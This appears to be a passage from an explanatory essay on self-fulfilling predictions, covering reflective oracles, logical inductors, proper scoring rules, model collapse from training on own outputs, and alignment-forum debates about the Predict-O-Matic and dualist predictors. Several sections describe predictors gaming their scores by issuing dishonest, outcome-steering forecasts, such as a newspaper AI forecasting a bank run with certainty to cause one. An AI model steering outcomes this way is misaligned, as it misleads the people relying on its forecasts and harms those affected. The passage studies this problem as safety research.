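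That exception keeps the inductor consistent when it faces a contrarian statement. An example is a series of statements, one for each day, of the form "On day n, the price of this statement is below 80 cents." If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the statement would be true, so traders would profit by buying. If it were clearly above, the statement would be false, so they would profit by selling. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 80 cents. It ends up so close that the traders can't tell which side it is on, and they can do no better than treat it as 80% likely to be below.

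The self-confirming counterpart is "On day n, the price of this statement is above 50 cents." We can derive its possible prices from the result about self-knowledge. Suppose the price stays around 90 cents. The inductor will learn that the price is above 50 cents and therefore that the statement is true, so the price must rise towards $1. If the price stays around 20 cents, the inductor will learn that the statement is false, so the price must fall towards zero. This argument fails only for prices close to 50 cents, where the inductor may be unable to tell which side of 50 cents the price is on.

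In the long run, every price must be close to $0, 50 cents or $1, the same three values as for the reflective oracle. The derivation doesn't show that the price settles on one of them, because each day brings a new statement and the price could be near $1 on some days and near $0 on others. It also doesn't show that any particular inductor will use all three.

*logical inductors in multistable situations*, an online forum exchange, discusses the general case in which several values are consistent. The questioner points out that none of these values offers traders a guaranteed profit, so the usual method of proof, which shows that traders could exploit a wrong price, cannot choose among them. A respondent answers that different logical inductors will give different answers and that the definition does not favour any of them. The algorithm in the paper does produce particular prices, but they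 depend on how much weight it gives to different possible programs.

The algorithm has another way of breaking ties. Each day it calculates what its traders will do and looks for prices that would leave them with almost no profit. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The algorithm goes through a list of all possible sets of prices and stops at the first one that works, so the order of the list determines which set it uses if several would work.

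The exchange also covers a case in which every value is consistent. An example is a share that pays out exactly its own price, whether that is 30 cents or 90. Nobody can gain or lose by trading it, so the market puts no pressure on the price.

### What determines the answer

| Reasoner | Contrarian case | Self-confirming case | What determines the self-confirming answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof system | "I am not provable" is unprovable | "I am provable" is provable | The rules of proof |
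| Program that checks for a proof that it returns A | Returns A, but the system cannot prove this | Returns A | Which label the code checks for |
| Reflective oracle, threshold 1/2 | Probability 1/2 | Probability 0, 1/2 or 1 | Nothing in the definition |
| Logical inductor, threshold 50 cents | Price approaches 50 cents | Prices near 0, 50 cents or $1 | The algorithm's weights and search order |

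For the oracle and the inductor, fixed-point theorems guarantee that a consistent answer exists, but when there are several, the procedure that finds one determines which it is. Löb's theorem gives a unique answer, but for the A-or-B program that answer changes when the programmer swaps the labels. More computing power would not narrow several consistent answers to one, since a reflective oracle already gives exact information about what every machine in its range will do and can still assign M a probability of 0, 1/2 or 1.

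## What accuracy scores reward when every answer comes true

Reflective oracles and logical inductors have to be consistent, but several answers to the same question can be consistent. People who build real predictors usually also score each forecast once they know the outcome, and they keep the predictor with the better average. Two consistent forecasts can get different scores, so scoring might help choose between them. When a predictor forecasts its own output, the usual scores only narrow the choice. They favor certainty over doubt, but they give a predictor that is certain of A the same score as one that is certain of B.

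### Why the usual scores reward honesty

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who announces a 0.8 chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

If the event has a true chance of q and the forecaster announces p, the expected loss is:

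q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right-hand side measures how uncertain the event is, and the second measures how wrong the forecast is. A weather forecast doesn't change q, so the forecaster can reduce only the second term, which is zero when p = q. If the chance of rain is 0.3, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.3, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5, and 0.30 for a forecast of 0.

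The *log score* instead penalizes the forecaster by −ln of the probability it gave to whatever happened. For the same 30% chance of rain, the average penalty is 0.61 for announcing 0.3 and 0.69 for announcing 0.5. Announcing 0 has an infinite expected penalty, because it might rain. Developers train language models on this loss, usually called *cross-entropy*.

Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability, as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome.

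### Certainty scores best

On a self-predicting question, the forecast affects the outcome. Since f(p) = p, the true chance q always equals p. The error term is therefore zero for every forecast, and the expected Brier loss is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5, 0.09 for a forecast of 0.9, and 0 for a forecast of 0 or 1. The log score follows the same pattern, with expected losses of 0.69, 0.33 and 0. The predictor's forecast thus determines the uncertainty term, which a weather forecaster cannot change.

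Another common test is *calibration*, which requires that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Every forecast on a self-predicting question passes this test. The Brier and log scores also reward forecasts near 0 or 1, which in ordinary forecasting rewards knowledge. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 0.3 every day is calibrated but has an average Brier penalty of 0.21, while one who can tell the wet days from the dry ones has a penalty of zero. On a self-predicting question, a predictor can get that perfect score without knowing anything, by forecasting 0 or 1.

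On a self-predicting question with k options, k different forecasts tie for the best score, each certain of a different option. The Brier loss adds up the squared gaps for all k options, and its expected value on such a question is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. With four options, the expected Brier loss is 0.75 for an even spread, 0.5 for an even split between two options, and 0 for certainty of any one. The corresponding log losses are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.

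A small change to the scoring rule can break this tie. Suppose an operator subtracts 0.01 from the loss whenever the outcome is A, whatever the forecast was. The rule is still proper, because a forecaster with no influence over the outcome can't affect whether the discount applies, so its best report on ordinary questions stays the same. On the A-or-B question, however, certainty of A now gives a loss of −0.01 and certainty of B gives a loss of 0, so a predictor that minimises its expected loss will always answer A. An operator who tested the rule only on ordinary questions would find that the same forecasts still do best.

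### Bob's leap

The philosopher Hilary Greaves discussed a human version of this problem in 2013. In her example, Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of making it equals his degree of confidence that he will. Greaves asks how confident it is rational for him to be, considering only the accuracy of his belief and not his wish to survive.

One answer treats belief as a means to accuracy. Bob's expected Brier loss is p(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0 or 1, so he should be certain. But certainty that he will fall is just as accurate as certainty that he will land safely. Bob has an excellent practical reason to prefer the second, but the question excluded practical reasons.

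The opposing answer is that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas Bob gains accuracy here by making the world fit his belief. On this view, we should hold fixed the chance that Bob's belief gives him and ask whether a different belief would describe that chance better. If Bob is 60% confident, his chance is 0.6, and no other belief describes it better. The same is true of any other degree of confidence, so this view doesn't require Bob to be certain, but it gives him no guidance on how confident to be.

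Neither verdict on Leap is obviously absurd, but a second example from Greaves, called Imps, makes the first answer harder to defend. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that the child in front of her is there, each of the ten has a one-half chance of coming out. If she is certain that the child is not there, all ten will come out. We can add up the Brier losses of her eleven beliefs in each case. If she believes what she sees, she loses nothing on the first child and 0.25 on each of the others, for a total of 2.5. If she denies what she sees, she loses 1 on the first child and nothing on the others. So if beliefs get credit for their effects, Emily's are more accurate overall when she denies what she sees.

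This matters to philosophers who try to derive the rules of rational belief, such as the laws of probability, from the aim of accuracy. They argue that breaking the rules is a bad way to achieve accuracy. If a belief's effects count, as they do when we choose means to any other end, breaking the rules is sometimes a good way to achieve it, and their argument fails. If the effects don't count, this objection fails, but these philosophers have to explain why someone who wants accuracy should ignore one way of getting more of it. I find neither option fully satisfying, and Greaves found a class of cases in which no theory of this kind seemed to match our intuitions.

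### A question that is almost self-predicting

The share-price formula, f(p) = αp + (1 − α)b, describes questions ranging from ordinary to self-predicting. When the influence α is below 1, the only honest forecast is b, the chance the event would have without that influence.

Suppose α = 0.99 and b = 0.3. A predictor that announces 0.5 produces a true chance of 0.498, so its forecast is off by 0.002. Detecting that error would take about 250,000 trials, and it adds only 0.000004 to the expected Brier loss.

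A forecast closer to certainty can score much better than an honest one. The honest forecast of 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.21. Announcing 0 lowers the true chance to 0.003, so the expected loss is also 0.003. A predictor that chooses its forecast to get the best expected score will therefore announce 0.

The same thing happens when the influence is much weaker. With α = 0.6, announcing 0 makes the true chance 0.12. The forecast is wrong, but its expected Brier loss is 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the honest forecast. The table shows the forecast with the lowest expected Brier loss at several strengths of influence, with b = 0.3 throughout.

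| Influence α | Best-scoring forecast | Resulting chance | Gap | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.233 | 0.287 | 0.053 | 0.207 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between forecast and truth is largest when the predictor has moderate influence. A predictor with weak influence gains little by moving the outcome, while under very strong influence the outcome follows the forecast so closely that even an extreme forecast is nearly true. An operator who checks only whether forecasts match outcomes would therefore be most likely to miss the problem when the predictor has the most influence.

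Once α is above one half, the best forecast under the Brier score is always 0 or 1. The expected penalty is (1 − α)b for announcing 0 and (1 − α)(1 − b) for announcing 1, so the predictor announces 0 if b is below one half and 1 if it is above. With α = 0.99 and b = 0.49, the penalties are 0.0049 and 0.0051. If b rises to 0.51, they swap and the forecast jumps from 0 to 1. A tiny difference in the outside world thus decides between two opposite forecasts, either of which would almost certainly come true if announced. At α = 1, both penalties are zero and the forecasts tie.

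The log score favors a less extreme forecast, because a forecast of 0 has an infinite expected penalty if the event can still happen. With α = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the best-scoring forecast is about 0.06, which is still less than half the resulting chance of about 0.16.

### How far a score-maximiser moves from the truth

The problem in these examples can arise under any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one where only the honest report gets the best expected score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* proves that for every such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function with only that fixed point under which some other forecast scores better.

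The proof starts from the self-predicting question, where every forecast is honest and some more extreme forecast scores better than the chosen fixed point. It then weakens the forecast's influence very slightly, so that the chosen point becomes the only fixed point. This hardly alters the scores, so the more extreme forecast still scores better, although it is no longer quite honest. The case with α = 0.99 works the same way.

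A second theorem shows that if we draw a smooth reaction function at random, under fairly mild conditions, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best-scoring forecast. When a predictor at a fixed point shifts its forecast slightly, the error term in the Brier formula grows with the square of the shift, while the uncertainty term changes in proportion to the shift. The error term is negligible for a small shift, so a small move in the right direction reduces the loss. The only exceptions are fixed points where a small shift doesn't move the outcome, or where moving the outcome doesn't change the uncertainty term, as at exactly 0.5.

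The paper also gives upper limits on the error. Let L be the steepest slope of the reaction function, which is α in the share-price formula. For a yes-or-no question, the best-scoring forecast differs from the resulting chance by at most L/2 under the Brier score and about 0.22L under the log score. If L is below 1, dividing these limits by 1 − L gives an upper limit on the forecast's distance from the fixed point. With L = 0.2, the Brier limits are 0.1 from the resulting chance and 0.125 from the fixed point. With L = 0.99, the limit from the fixed point is 49.5, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

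No better general limit on that distance is possible as L approaches 1. In one of the paper's examples, the resulting chance is almost equal to the forecast for forecasts up to 0.8 and stays at 0.8 for higher ones, so 0.8 is the only fixed point. Announcing 0.8 has an expected Brier loss of 0.16. Announcing 0 produces a chance of 0.024 and an expected loss of 0.024, so the predictor scores much better with this nearly accurate forecast, even though it is far from the fixed point.

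Scores also favour some fixed points over others when there are several. The paper proves that a fixed point between others never has the best score among them. Its example is a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while the bank's customers read the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, with Brier losses of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so forecasting a calm bank (0.1) and forecasting a probable run (0.9) tie for the best score among honest forecasts. If the AI can also give dishonest forecasts, its best choice under the paper's formula is to forecast a run with certainty. That forecast produces a run with probability 0.946 and has a loss of 0.054, whereas no forecast on the calm side has a loss below about 0.078.

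### Whether a better scoring rule would help

For yes-or-no questions, the paper shows that a suitable proper scoring rule can make the gap between forecast and outcome as small as we like, provided we know a limit on L. The rules in its proof are hard to use because the penalty for a small error grows exponentially with the forecast. To keep the gap below 0.01 when L = 1, such a rule penalizes a small error near two thirds about 17 million times as heavily as the same error near one half. A further theorem shows that penalties vary exponentially under every rule with this guarantee.

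Even these rules give some fixed points better scores than others. The exponential rule always gives a better score to honest forecasts in which the first of two outcomes is more likely. On the A-or-B question, it therefore favours whichever answer the designer happened to list first.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. A forecast over three outcomes can vary in two directions, so there is a path of forecasts that would all get the same score if they were honest. In the proof, the world becomes more favourable as the forecast moves along this path, and the predictor gains more from this change than it loses by being wrong. When L is small, the error that remains under any rule is at least proportional to L.

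To estimate the size of such errors, the researchers generated random worlds with five possible outcomes, whose probabilities depended linearly on the forecast. In the 948 cases where their calculation finished, the forecast with the best Brier score was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities, in straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers. Its average distance from the fixed point was 0.15. The errors didn't require unusual cases, though these are toy worlds and real forecasts might have much less influence on outcomes.

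### Maximising a score and matching a belief

These results all assume a predictor that compares forecasts by the scores they would lead to, taking into account how each forecast affects the outcome. A predictor could instead try only to match its forecast to what it believes will happen. It would take the chance of the event as given, choose the best forecast for that chance, and then check whether the chance was still the same given that forecast.

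*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* describes this second kind of predictor as a game between two players. One picks a forecast and tries to match the other's belief. The other picks that belief and tries to match what would happen after the forecast. If they move at the same time, the forecast is a fixed point if and only if neither player can do better by changing their choice. If the forecaster moves first and anticipates the other player's response, it can choose a forecast for the response it will produce, which makes it a score-maximiser again.

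With α = 0.6 and b = 0.3, a predictor that starts at 0.5 and repeatedly matches its forecast to the result moves to 0.42, then 0.372, then 0.343, and approaches the honest answer of 0.3. A score-maximiser with the same information forecasts 0. With α = 0.99, the matching predictor still approaches 0.3, but it takes about 69 steps to cover half the distance. With α = 1, it stays wherever it started.

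The matching predictor has to know how its forecast affects the outcome to find one that stays true, so it isn't consequence-blind. Unlike the score-maximiser, though, it doesn't choose a forecast for the sake of that effect. The paper links the two kinds of predictor to theories that Greaves compared. The score-maximiser follows an evidential theory, which judges each belief by how accurate it would be if one held it. The matching predictor behaves like someone following a deliberational version of causal theory, which accepts only beliefs that remain best once one has settled on them. In Leap, either extreme is best under the evidential theory, while any degree of confidence is acceptable under the deliberational one.

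Evaluators face the same choice when they decide what to compare a predictor with. They could compare its score with the best score any forecast would have earned, given the outcome that forecast would have caused. This favours the score-maximiser. Or they could hold the actual outcomes fixed and measure how much better a forecaster who knew their true chances would have scored. The paper proves that the average shortfall on this second measure goes to zero over time exactly when the average prediction error does. On a self-predicting question, the shortfall is zero for every forecast. Some training methods have a similar effect because their updates treat the outcome as given, which is known as a *stop-gradient*.

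The matching predictor is the more honest of the two, and the paper suggests that it would probably be safer, since it doesn't steer towards a fixed point to improve its score. But on a self-predicting question it can settle on any probability from 0 to 1, whereas a score-maximiser with a symmetric score has only two forecasts to choose between. One precaution the paper mentions is to use a matching predictor only where there is a single, desirable fixed point, which is never the case for a self-predicting question.

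## What happens when a model is trained on its own outputs

A score-maximiser and a matching predictor can have the same knowledge and scoring rule. The training method largely determines which one developers get. Suppose a model answers the A-or-B question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Some training methods keep those percentages the same on average, while others push the model to always give the same answer.

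### Whether training counts the model's effect on the answer

Developers usually train a model by *gradient descent*. They measure its loss on an example, work out how a small change to each of its internal numbers would change the loss, and shift each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose one of these numbers, θ, sets the model's probability p of answering A through the usual formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that raising θ makes A more likely.

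Under the log score, a recorded answer of A raises θ in proportion to 1 − p, and a recorded answer of B lowers it in proportion to p. If the true frequency of A is q, the average change in θ is proportional to q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p. Ordinary training therefore moves the model's prediction towards the true frequency.

If the model supplies the answers itself and the training program treats them as outside data (a stop-gradient), then q = p and the average push on θ is zero. When p is 70%, A comes up seven times in ten and raises θ by 0.3 units, while B comes up three times in ten and lowers it by 0.7 units, so the two effects cancel. They also cancel at every other value of p, so the model has no tendency to leave its starting point.

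The result changes if the program also accounts for the fact that raising θ makes the model answer A more often. At 70%, an answer of A has a loss of 0.36 and an answer of B has a loss of 1.20, so giving more A answers lowers the average loss. This adds a push of p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 0.18 at p = 0.7. The push is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when p is below it, so training lowers the model's *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty, until the model is certain of whichever answer it favoured at the start. A model at exactly 0.5 would stay there until something disturbed it.

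Developers get the first result by default when they save a model's answers as text and train on the text later, because the calculation can't trace the saved words back to θ. However, a stop-gradient doesn't rule out all steering. *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* warns that an oracle trained this way may still optimise outcomes to find a fixed point. On a self-predicting question, every forecast is already a fixed point, so the oracle has nothing to search for.

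### Refitting the 70/30 model to its own answers

Even when the average push is zero, chance can move the model a long way over repeated rounds. Suppose developers ask the 70/30 model the question 100 times and set its new probabilities to the frequencies in its answers. If it answers A 74 times, the next version gives A 74%. It could about as easily have answered A 66 times. The expected figure is still 70%, but a typical deviation is 4.6 percentage points. The next round starts from the new figure, and training has no tendency to return the model to 70%.

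This continues until one answer disappears. A model that gives A a probability of 100% always answers A, so refitting can't bring B back. We can measure diversity as the chance that two separate answers differ, which is 2p(1 − p), or 0.42 at the start. Refitting to n answers multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/n. With n = 100, it falls by 1% a round and halves in about 69 rounds. With n = 1,000, halving takes about 693 rounds.

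The expected share of A stays at 70%, but every run eventually ends at 0% or 100%, so 70% of runs must end at 100% and the rest at 0%. This takes about 122 rounds on average for n = 100, according to a standard approximation from population genetics. With the full gradient, this model would always end at 100%.

Geneticists call this process the *Wright-Fisher model*. Each generation is a random sample of the last, and in a finite population one variant of a gene eventually replaces the others, even if it has no advantage. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) interprets the loss of variety in language models the same way. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) proves more generally that the average behaviour stays the same while individual models become noisier. If each round uses a fixed number of samples, the process stops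 changing after a finite but random time.

Real neural networks don't copy frequencies exactly. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compared trained networks with the Wright-Fisher model and found that they behave like random drift plus a measurable bias in one direction. Even a small bias can matter more than the starting point. Suppose the network's bias raises the odds of B by 2% a round. With n = 100, the geneticists' formula for a variant with a slight advantage gives B a 71% chance of taking over from a 30% start. With n = 1,000, B almost always takes over, because a larger sample reduces the role of chance.

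The settings that developers use to generate text can also remove diversity. One setting, *temperature*, makes likely words even more likely when it is below 1. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes an experiment that trained GPT-2, a small language model, on radiology reports over four generations. The researchers generated text at a temperature of 0.7 and kept only the most likely words that together made up 95% of the probability. If we apply those settings to the 70/30 model and assume an unlimited number of samples, so that chance plays no part, the share of A rises to 77%, 85% and 92% in the first three rounds. In the fourth, it would be 97%, so the 95% rule removes B and the model becomes certain of A.

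### The 2019 argument that training favours predictable outcomes

In January 2019, before the Predict-O-Matic story appeared, a writer on an AI alignment forum argued that a system trained only to predict could behave like an agent. The writer imagined a predictor that learns to forecast what a camera in an AI laboratory will show. The researchers consult its forecasts when they hire people and choose projects, so its forecasts affect what the camera later records. A powerful predictor would learn this and give forecasts that came true once the researchers had read them. If several forecasts would come true, the writer claimed, it would give the one with the best score.

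In one of the writer's examples, two colleagues, Alice and Bob, suspect each other of plotting. If the predictor forecasts that Alice will denounce Bob, he spreads rumours about her and she does denounce him. If it forecasts that she will support him, he tries to make peace and she supports him. The writer argues that the predictor would choose whichever future was easier to predict. In a more extreme example, the predictor would find a speech that made people repeat it and then behave in some very predictable way.

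A commenter objected that reflective oracles don't automatically minimise any loss. The writer replied that training acts on the whole neural network, so if the network contains a procedure for finding fixed points, training should favour procedures that find high-scoring ones.

The commenter answered with a counterexample. A machine M asks an oracle whether M's own chance of returning 1 is above 0.3. If the oracle replies yes, M tosses a biased coin and returns 1 with probability 0.9. If the oracle replies no, M returns 0. Two of the consistent solutions are stable:

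- The oracle always replies no, so M always returns 0. A correct forecast of M has an expected log loss of zero.
- The oracle always replies yes, so M returns 1 with probability 0.9. A correct forecast has an expected log loss of 0.33.

The commenter then described a search procedure similar to gradient descent. It starts with an oracle that replies yes half the time and runs M a million times. M returns 1 in about 45% of these runs, which is above 0.3, so the right reply is yes. The procedure moves the oracle's probability of replying yes 1% of the way towards 1, from 0.5 to 0.505, and repeats this thousands of times. The oracle ends up replying yes almost always, which is the solution with the worse score.

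The starting point determines which solution the search reaches, and the procedure never compares the solutions' scores. If the oracle returns yes with probability x, M returns 1 with probability 0.9x, which is above 0.3 whenever x is above one third. The search ends at the noisy solution if x starts above one third and at the predictable one if x starts below it.

The writer defended a narrower claim, about models that affect the world only through random samples of their forecasts, but later withdrew the argument because of the following case. Suppose A and B are two futures that would each come true if forecast, and the model currently gives them 70% and 30%. The outcomes then occur in those proportions, so the model already matches its target, even if it predicts the details of B well and those of A badly. Further training improves its predictions of A's details but doesn't move probability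 from A to B. The writer concluded that the model would settle on a mixture set by its learning bias, with more weight on simpler futures, and wouldn't optimise in the sense originally claimed.

I think the retraction is right about gradient descent with the target held fixed. But the revised conclusion still allows predictable futures to become more common. A learning bias towards simpler futures could have much the same result as the optimisation the writer first described, if those futures are also easier to predict.

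### Methods that select for a better score

The original claim holds for some other training methods. One example from the forum discussion is *random search*, which tries many settings of a model and keeps the one that performs best. If we test a thousand versions of the model on the A-or-B question, each with a different p, the versions closest to certainty will score best on their own answers. In the commenter's example, a method that ran both stable solutions and compared their losses would keep the predictable one.

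Population-based training, in which developers repeatedly copy the best models and discard the worst, has the same effect. Developers who use only gradient descent can cause it by accident if they train several models and release the one that best predicts the outcomes of its own forecasts. Some models reach certainty by chance, and the developers choose one of those, even if training pushed none of them towards it.

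The claim also holds under *reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward, if the reward is predictive accuracy. Answering A earns the 70/30 model a better score than answering B, so training makes A more common, as the full gradient does. The forum writer thought it would be perverse to train a predictor this way, because reinforcement learning discards information about how to improve each forecast and learns more slowly. Developers now routinely use it on language models, but mostly to reward useful answers or completed tasks, which doesn't by itself reward self-fulfilling forecasts.

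Developers can introduce other preferences when they filter a model's outputs before retraining on them. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) describes earlier research showing that if people or a reward model do the filtering, retraining implicitly optimises for their preferences. Suppose a filter keeps every A answer but discards one in ten B answers. Even though each training step treats its data as given, this slight preference would take a model from 30% A to about 97% A after 40 rounds, if each round used a very large sample.

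### Model collapse and the effect of real data

Researchers have studied repeated retraining mainly because AI-generated text is filling the internet, where developers collect training data. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to *model collapse*, which *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes as a model performing worse with each round of training until it becomes useless. That paper notes that definitions vary. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) uses a more formal one, under which a model collapses if its fitted values shrink to zero or to a small part of their possible range. The 70/30 model fits this definition because, with n = 100, its fitted value could be any of 101 numbers but ends at one of two.

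Most of this work concerns grounded questions, for which real data exist. If a share r of each training set is real and the true frequency of A is b, the expected new probability is rb + (1 − r)p. This is the share-price formula with an influence of α = 1 − r, so b is the only fixed point whenever r is above zero. The table shows what this implies for training sets of 100 examples, each with a chance r of being real.

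| Share of real data | Rounds to halve the expected distance from b | Long-run diversity, compared with real data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | 0% |
| 1% | 69 | 66% |
| 10% | 7 | 95% |
| 25% | 2.4 | 98% |

Recent papers agree with the broad pattern. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps them stable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. But *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. These results are compatible because they concern different failures. A little real data can prevent diversity from vanishing, but the model can still have a small error from a little faulty synthetic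 data, and a larger training set of the same mixture won't remove it.

Developers can also keep all their old data and add each new batch to it. If the 70/30 model starts with 100 recorded answers and adds 100 of its own each round, each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total. The model keeps more than 99% of its expected diversity however many rounds it goes through, and it typically settles within about four percentage points of 70%, whether or not 70% was right. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) similarly argues that accumulating data can prevent collapse but can't improve a model over successive rounds.

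Real data may also arrive too late to restore what a model has lost. In the simple refitting model, a single real example of B is enough to bring B back. But *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* describes a population of models that adopts its own collapsed output as its new reference and never recovers the lost items, whatever real data it receives afterwards.

Real data can't supply a true frequency b for a self-predicting question, because none exists. A new version of the model can learn to predict answers saved from an earlier version, since those are fixed, but they don't make either answer correct when the new version has to give its own reply. If developers also trained the model on human-written replies to the A-or-B question, it would move towards the frequencies in those replies. Its answer would then be stable, but it would reflect the writers' habits.

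## Forecasting a system the predictor takes to be itself or its like

When developers refit a model to its own answers, it can drift to one of them without representing itself. A predictor that reasons about the world can allow for the effect of its own answer, but only if its picture of the world includes the predictor and connects it to the answer it is about to give. Researchers disagree about whether training would produce this connection. A related difficulty arises when the predictor forecasts a copy of itself or a similarly trained model.

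### Maxwell's dualist predictor

John Maxwell imagined a predictor that models the whole world coarsely and adds detail wherever it seems to matter. Suppose it needs to model the next forecast of a machine called the Predict-O-Matic. Simulating that machine in detail would lead to an endless regress, so a well-designed program would use a coarse description, such as "this machine's bad forecasts tend to come true." The program still wouldn't treat the machine as itself. Maxwell called such a predictor a *dualist* because it treats itself as separate from the world it models.

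He thought dualism was the likely default, and that programmers would have to write special code to make a predictor single itself out. He also argued that a predictor can't use its answer as a premise while still working it out. Checking whether an answer would remain true once given is an extra step, which he illustrated with a stock analyst who thinks a share is overvalued. The analyst notices that publishing this opinion would bring the price down, and looks for a column that would still be true after publication. A program that only turns data into forecasts doesn't make that check.

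Abram Demski replied that a predictor may be able to predict roughly what it will answer without seeing the answer in advance. If it has answered A to 95 of the last 100 similar questions, that record is good evidence about its next answer. He added that such predictions have limits, because a predictor that begins to anticipate its own shifts may change too quickly to learn about them.

### Whether simplicity favours a predictor that identifies with its self-model

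Evan Hubinger argued in the comments that training would work against dualism. If the data contain so much about the predictor that the network has to represent it, the network then holds the same information twice, once in the procedure it uses to make predictions and once in its model of the world. A simpler network would use one procedure for both, and training tends to favour simple networks. Hubinger equated this sharing with what Maxwell had called an "ego".

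Maxwell objected that training data rarely describe the network that learns from them. He suggested that a compression program gets no special advantage when it compresses its own source code. Hubinger answered that the pressure towards simplicity applies to the network, not the data. In a model such as GPT-2, programmers write very little of the prediction procedure and training supplies the rest, so the network already contains the information it would otherwise duplicate.

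Maxwell accepted that a network's own predictions might be unusually easy for it to predict, but denied that this made it aware of itself as an entity. We can expect every stapler to work like the others without concluding that they are all the same stapler. Hubinger still disagreed when the exchange ended.

Hubinger's argument better supports the claim that a network reuses its own procedure to forecast the machine than the claim that it identifies with the machine. A network that reuses its procedure may forecast the machine's answers very well, but to identify with the machine, it must also treat the machine's next answer and its own next output as a single event. Reusing the procedure doesn't remove the endless regress either.

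Training on historical text neither rewards nor penalizes a model for accounting for its own influence, so it doesn't settle whether the model will do so. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that such text includes forecasts by earlier models and examples of people reasoning about the effects of their own forecasts. A model could acquire that kind of reasoning by learning to predict people who use it.

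They also describe two ways a model might come to treat a text as its own. It may know that it wrote the text, or it may infer this as the most likely explanation of what it reads. They expect recognition to be easier than writing text that nobody could tell from the real thing, because some properties are easier to check than to produce. For example, anyone can check the prime factors of a huge number by multiplying them, but finding them may be practically impossible.

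In one anecdote, a version of GPT-3.5 had just written an article on the future of AI when researchers asked it who the author was. It answered "an AI writer", but when they asked at the top of the page, before the article, it answered "Sophia". This is weak evidence of self-recognition, since further training may have taught the model to describe itself as an AI, and the researchers got different outputs when they tried again later. Other researchers have since tested this more systematically.

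A model that recognizes a text as its own could still continue it as though it had found it on the internet, or it could reason that the continuation is whatever it would write next. The model is predicting its own output only if it takes the second approach.

### Loops that need no self-recognition

Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, showed that a predictor can reach a self-fulfilling forecast merely by treating some machine as always right. Maxwell later noticed that *beam search*, a common search method that keeps many partial stories and drops the improbable ones, could have the same effect. Suppose the search keeps a million stories, each with a different announcement by that machine. The predictor rates stories in which the announcement turns out false as improbable, so the search drops them, and only self-fulfilling announcements remain.

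A failed self-simulation could also produce the loop. Suppose the predictor simulates a less powerful version of itself, which simulates a still weaker one, until the version at the bottom crashes. The version above it predicts what happens after a crash, the next one predicts what happens after that forecast, and so on up to the real predictor. Each layer applies the reaction function once more, which may bring the forecast closer to a fixed point. But on the A-or-B question, the layers pass up the lowest working version's answer unchanged. On the contrarian question, each layer reverses the answer below it, so the final answer depends on whether the number of layers is odd or even.

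Maxwell had offered a prize for explaining how a dualist predictor could go wrong, and he awarded it to a commenter called Bunthut. In Bunthut's example, the predictor has a coarse belief that a metal box on the user's desk always gives whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. The user asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The predictor infers that this depends on the user's efforts, which depend on the box's forecast. A low forecast would make the user rely more on paper and so buy more paperclips. The predictor therefore expects the box to give the lowest self-fulfilling forecast, and reports that forecast as the correct answer.

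The box is the predictor itself, although the predictor doesn't model the box as itself. The predictor has no preference for paperclips, but its belief about how the box breaks ties now determines how it breaks its own. Even if the belief started as a mistake, the predictor makes it true by acting on it.

Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, described a predictor that doesn't know forecasts can affect anything. It assumes that A has a fixed chance of happening in each round, and it draws each prediction at random according to its current estimate of that chance. But a prediction of A actually comes true 99% of the time, and a prediction of B always does. If the predictor says B in half the rounds, B happens in 50.5% of them, so the estimate moves slightly towards B. Kosoy argued that the predictor eventually always predicts B.

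This could take an extremely long time. If the predictor estimates A's chance from A's frequency in all past rounds, the expected estimate falls in proportion to n^(−0.01), where n is the number of rounds. For the expected estimate to halve, n must grow by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. In any realistic run, luck in the early rounds would matter far more than the 1% advantage.

### Forecasting a similar system

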